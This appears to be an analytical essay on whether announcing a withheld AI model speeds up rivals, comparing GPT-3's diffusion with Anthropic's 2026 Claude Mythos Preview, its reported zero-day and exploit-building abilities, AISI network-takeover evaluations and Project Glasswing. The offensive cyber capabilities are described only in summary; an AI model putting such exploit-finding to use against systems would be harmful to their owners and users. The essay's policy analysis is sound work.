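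This is good evidence that withholding a model can prompt people to copy it, since the students would have had little reason to copy a model they could download. But the effect on timing was modest. Their copy came out about 11 weeks before OpenAI's release and six months after OpenAI could have released the model. OpenAI had also described its method and published smaller versions, so the students had far more than an announcement to work from.

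### What GPT-3 taught DeepMind and Google

GPT-3, announced in May 2020, was more than a hundred times as large as GPT-2. OpenAI described the method in detail but let outsiders use the model only through its own service. For Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Cottier studied GPT-3 and eight similar models to learn how the technology spread. The main obstacles were the cost of computing and a shortage of experienced people. He ranks publicity about GPT-3's abilities as the factor that most sped up other developers, ahead of free computing from sponsors and open-source training tools.

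This ranking makes sense even though publicity doesn't provide computers, because DeepMind and Google already had the computers, data and engineers. According to Cottier, they hadn't realized how useful such a model would be or how predictably its performance would improve with size.

Suppose a company would gain $200 million from a working model and expects to spend $49 million on computing, which is Cottier's estimate for GPT-3 including trial and error. It should start if it thinks the chance of success is above about 25%. If it thinks the chance is 15%, it would wait, but an announcement that raised its estimate to 95% would lead it to start. A group with only $2 million still couldn't start after the announcement, because it couldn't pay for the computing.

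Cottier also estimated the value of various kinds of published or missing information. He is 90% confident that each range contains the true value.

| Information | Whom it affected | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge that GPT-3 existed | DeepMind and Google | Work on larger models came 6 months sooner (1 to 18) |
| GPT-3's published training settings | EleutherAI, a volunteer research group | Saved 1 month (0 to 3) |
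| No open training code | EleutherAI | Cost 2 months (1 to 6) |
| No open training code | Meta | Cost 2 weeks (1 to 6) |
| No large open dataset, or code to prepare one | EleutherAI | Cost 4 weeks (1 to 10) |

The published settings would also save anyone copying the model about 8% of the computing cost, or about half a million dollars on a project like Meta's, which cost roughly $6 million. So the richest companies gained mostly from learning that GPT-3 worked, while smaller groups gained more from the method and code.

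The six-month figure is an informed guess. Geoffrey Irving, who moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019, told Cottier that DeepMind had begun building larger models soon after he arrived, but that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". A researcher at another laboratory thought GPT-3 had moved others in this direction about a year early. Both people were close to the decisions, so their statements are better evidence than release dates.

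The evidence from GPT-3 doesn't isolate the effect of the announcement. Cottier thinks OpenAI had finished training the model seven months before the paper came out, so other laboratories may have heard about it by then. He can't tell how much of the effect came from inside knowledge, the paper or the excitement that followed. That excitement surged only when people with access to OpenAI's service began posting examples on Twitter, and a model that outsiders can't try doesn't get that sort of publicity.

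Believing that GPT-3's approach worked also didn't make the model cheap to copy. The first deliberate and successful replication, Meta's OPT-175B, came out in May 2022, two years after GPT-3. Its final training run cost about $1.7 million, compared with $12 million for GPT-3, largely because chips had improved.

Cottier acknowledges that he drew on a handful of cases from one narrow field, that many of his figures could be off by a factor of ten, and that some of his conclusions rest on intuition. He ranked publicity above every other factor by judging cases he knows well, and another researcher could rank the factors differently.

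### The announcement of Claude Mythos Preview

In late March 2026, a mistake in the system that runs Anthropic's website exposed internal documents describing a new model as a step change in performance. Anthropic confirmed the model existed and announced it on 7 April as Claude Mythos Preview, according to *The Zero-Day Monster*, a newsletter article from the following week.

Anthropic published a great deal about what Mythos Preview could do. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* mentions a 245-page technical document. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and had combined four flaws into an exploit that broke out of a browser's protections. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, almost never built exploits unaided in the same tests. Anthropic also said it had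 not trained Mythos Preview for security work and that these skills came from general improvements in coding and reasoning.

*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic withheld the model and the details of nearly all the flaws, 99% of which had no fix yet. For many of the flaws, Anthropic published only hashes.

Anthropic gave selected defenders access to the model through Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their own software before a similar model became widely available. Access went to twelve partners, including Amazon's cloud business, Apple, Microsoft and the security company CrowdStrike, and to about 40 other organisations responsible for critical software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits. Google was also a partner, so at least one rival learned more about the model than the public did.

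*Anthropic Debuts New "Safe" Mythos AI Model* (Mallett, 2026) reported that Anthropic launched a public version with restrictions in June. In October its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had held Mythos back for four months, according to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026). The Russian-language article *Anthropic отложила широкий доступ к Mythos на четыре месяца из-за рисков кибератак* (2026) adds that the release was originally planned for February. If so, the public learned of the model through the leak roughly two months into the delay, and the release came about two months later.

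The announcement immediately sent shares in five security companies down by between 5% and 11%. *The Zero-Day Monster* also attributes two larger responses to the launch, but by its own dates both came earlier. Bloomberg reported the day before the launch that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were sharing intelligence about Chinese companies copying their models. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the heads of the leading AI companies in the week before the launch. If Mythos was the reason for the call, Vance and Bessent had heard about it through the leak or in private.

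### When other models caught up

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested many models on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network that a model has to take over in 32 steps, starting from a foothold inside it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish.

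| Model | Who could use it | Result on "The Last Ones" |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | Selected organisations from 7 April | Finished 3 of 10 attempts |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | The public by 30 April | Finished 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | AISI had tested it by May | Finished 6 of 10 |
| GLM-5.2, from China's Z.ai | Anyone could download it from 16 June | Reached step 11 on average |
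| Kimi K3, from China's Moonshot AI | The public from 16 July, as a download later | Finished 1 of 10, reached step 17 on average |

The GPT-5.5 result and the second Mythos Preview result come from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. On AISI's hardest short tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time and Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. These rates are too close to rank the two models. Willison (2026) noted on 30 April that GPT-5.5 was comparable to Mythos but, unlike Mythos, was available to anyone.

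Kimi K3's single success makes it look closer to Mythos than it was. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by UK AISI and CAISI, the American government's testing centre, evaluators gave models 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. The strongest models turned an average of 20 of them into exploits that could run any code the attacker chose, while Kimi K3 produced no such exploits.

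By autumn an open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run, may have caught up. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, says that GLM-5.3 had crossed the Mythos threshold "by all measures". This is his own assessment, not an AISI result, but the research group Epoch AI has used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from the computer of anyone who opened it in Firefox. GLM-5.3 was released about five months after the April announcement, more than a month before Lambert first made his claim in October.

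### Did the announcement cause any of it?

The timing of GPT-5.5 can't show whether the Mythos announcement sped up OpenAI's work, because only 23 days passed between the announcement and Willison's post. Meta needed 78 days to produce OPT-175B, a much smaller project for which it had a published recipe, and the final training run alone took 33. OpenAI must have been working on GPT-5.5 well before 7 April, and almost certainly before the March leak. The announcement could still have influenced the release date or the safeguards, but the test results wouldn't show that.

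Kimi K3 came out 100 days after the announcement, and GLM-5.3 came out later. Their developers, Moonshot and Z.ai, therefore had time to react, for instance by adding more training on code. One could check whether they did by comparing their pace before and after the announcement.

AISI's measurements show progress speeding up before anyone outside Anthropic had heard of Mythos. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of the security tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months. Open-weight models were also catching up faster. They trailed the best closed models by 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, and AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates the more recent gap at 4 to 7 months. DeepSeek V4-Pro, one of the two models the newer figure is based on, came out in about April,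 too early for the announcement to have affected its development.

If Lambert is right about GLM-5.3, its lag of about five months was normal for 2026. That is evidence against a large effect, but it doesn't rule one out. Mythos Preview was one of the biggest jumps AISI had measured, so a follower that closed the gap in the usual time had to improve faster than usual.

Distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of another developer's model, could also have helped. In February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fake accounts. Competitors can distil a model only if they can query it, so withholding Mythos prevented them from distilling it, and announcing it didn't change that. From late April, however, anyone could query GPT-5.5.

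The Mythos announcement may also have sped up rivals less than GPT-3 did. Cottier estimates that GPT-3 arrived about 11 months earlier than people in the field expected, so the news changed minds about what was worth funding. By 2026, every large developer was already spending heavily on models that write code. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI regards skill at cyberattacks as a by-product of such general progress, and Anthropic said the same about Mythos. The announcement therefore gave rivals a reason to continue their existing work.

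Stronger evidence would be a remark like Irving's about GPT-3, or a budget, hiring plan or research programme that changed after 7 April with Mythos as the stated reason. Without such evidence, the claim that Mythos sped up other developers depends mainly on the analogy with GPT-3.

The announcement probably had more effect on people who search for flaws than on people who build models. Those searching for flaws learned that language models could find thousands of serious ones, and they could act on this the same day with the models they already had. AISLE's test of eight cheap models on Anthropic's published examples was one such response. Others, including criminals, presumably used their tools to search code beyond those examples. But public models were improving quickly, and many of these people would have noticed what models could do within weeks anyway.

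Attacks and disclosures did surge later. Lambert describes a wave of critical flaws in October that people began calling "Black October". It included the PHP flaws and others in GitLab, a software-development platform. But by then more than six months had passed since the announcement, and several capable models were open to everyone, so the wave is poor evidence about what attackers learned in April.

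### Time, marketing and warning

AISI describes the lag between closed and open-weight models as preparation time for defenders. Glasswing's partners had the model for at most 23 days before the public could use anything comparable and, if Lambert is right, about five months before an unrestricted equivalent existed. By November, developers had patched about one in eight of the open-source flaws that Anthropic reported, which suggests that the partners used only part of that time well. That figure leaves out whatever companies such as Apple and Microsoft repaired in their own products.

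However, the time came from withholding the model, which Anthropic could have done without telling the public. Kaminsky's group prepared its patches in secret for 99 days. Glasswing might not have stayed secret as long, because it involved about 50 organisations and the thousands of bug reports that followed would have made people curious. After the March leak, Anthropic could choose only how much to confirm, and a vague rumour of a powerful hacking model would have alerted attackers while giving defenders little to act on.

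Lambert has questioned whether the precautions were needed. In April the podcaster Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals got hold of Mythos. Lambert answered in the autumn that GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month and little had changed, so an open Mythos in April would have been more or less fine. He has since become less sure. The lack of trouble in September doesn't show that an April release would have been safe, because defenders had spent the months in between finding and repairing flaws.

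Others saw the announcement as advertising. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI researcher, dismissed it as "BS from self-delusion", according to Starry Hope's *Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing*. The same article quotes Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who said nobody could judge Anthropic's numbers without knowing how many of the model's findings were false alarms. Fox replies in *5 Takes on Mythos* that a company that has spent more than a billion dollars on a model loses money by not selling it, and would be unlikely to do that for publicity.

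Fox's reply is reasonable but incomplete, since Anthropic gave up only about two months of public sales after the announcement and got worldwide attention in return. Anthropic could still have been right about the model, and AISI's test is stronger evidence that it was. In April, Mythos Preview did something in the test that no model had done before, although the network had no defenders watching it and there was no penalty for setting off alarms.

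Khlaaf's complaint also matters to people who had to decide how to respond. A hospital that read the announcement couldn't tell which of its systems were at risk, and unless it was one of the roughly 50 organisations chosen for access, it couldn't use the model to check. It could still install updates faster and tighten access to its network, as AISI advised. A company that heard nothing until GPT-5.5 came out would have had up to about three weeks less to take these steps.

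Schneier (2026), in *Mythos Sets the World on Edge*, wanted more disclosure without a wider release. He called for independent audits, mandatory publication of overall performance figures, and funded access for academic and civil-society researchers. He objected to leaving such decisions to the company that built the model. Performance figures, including the rate of false alarms, would help defenders decide how urgently to act. Rivals would learn little from them beyond what the announcement had already revealed.
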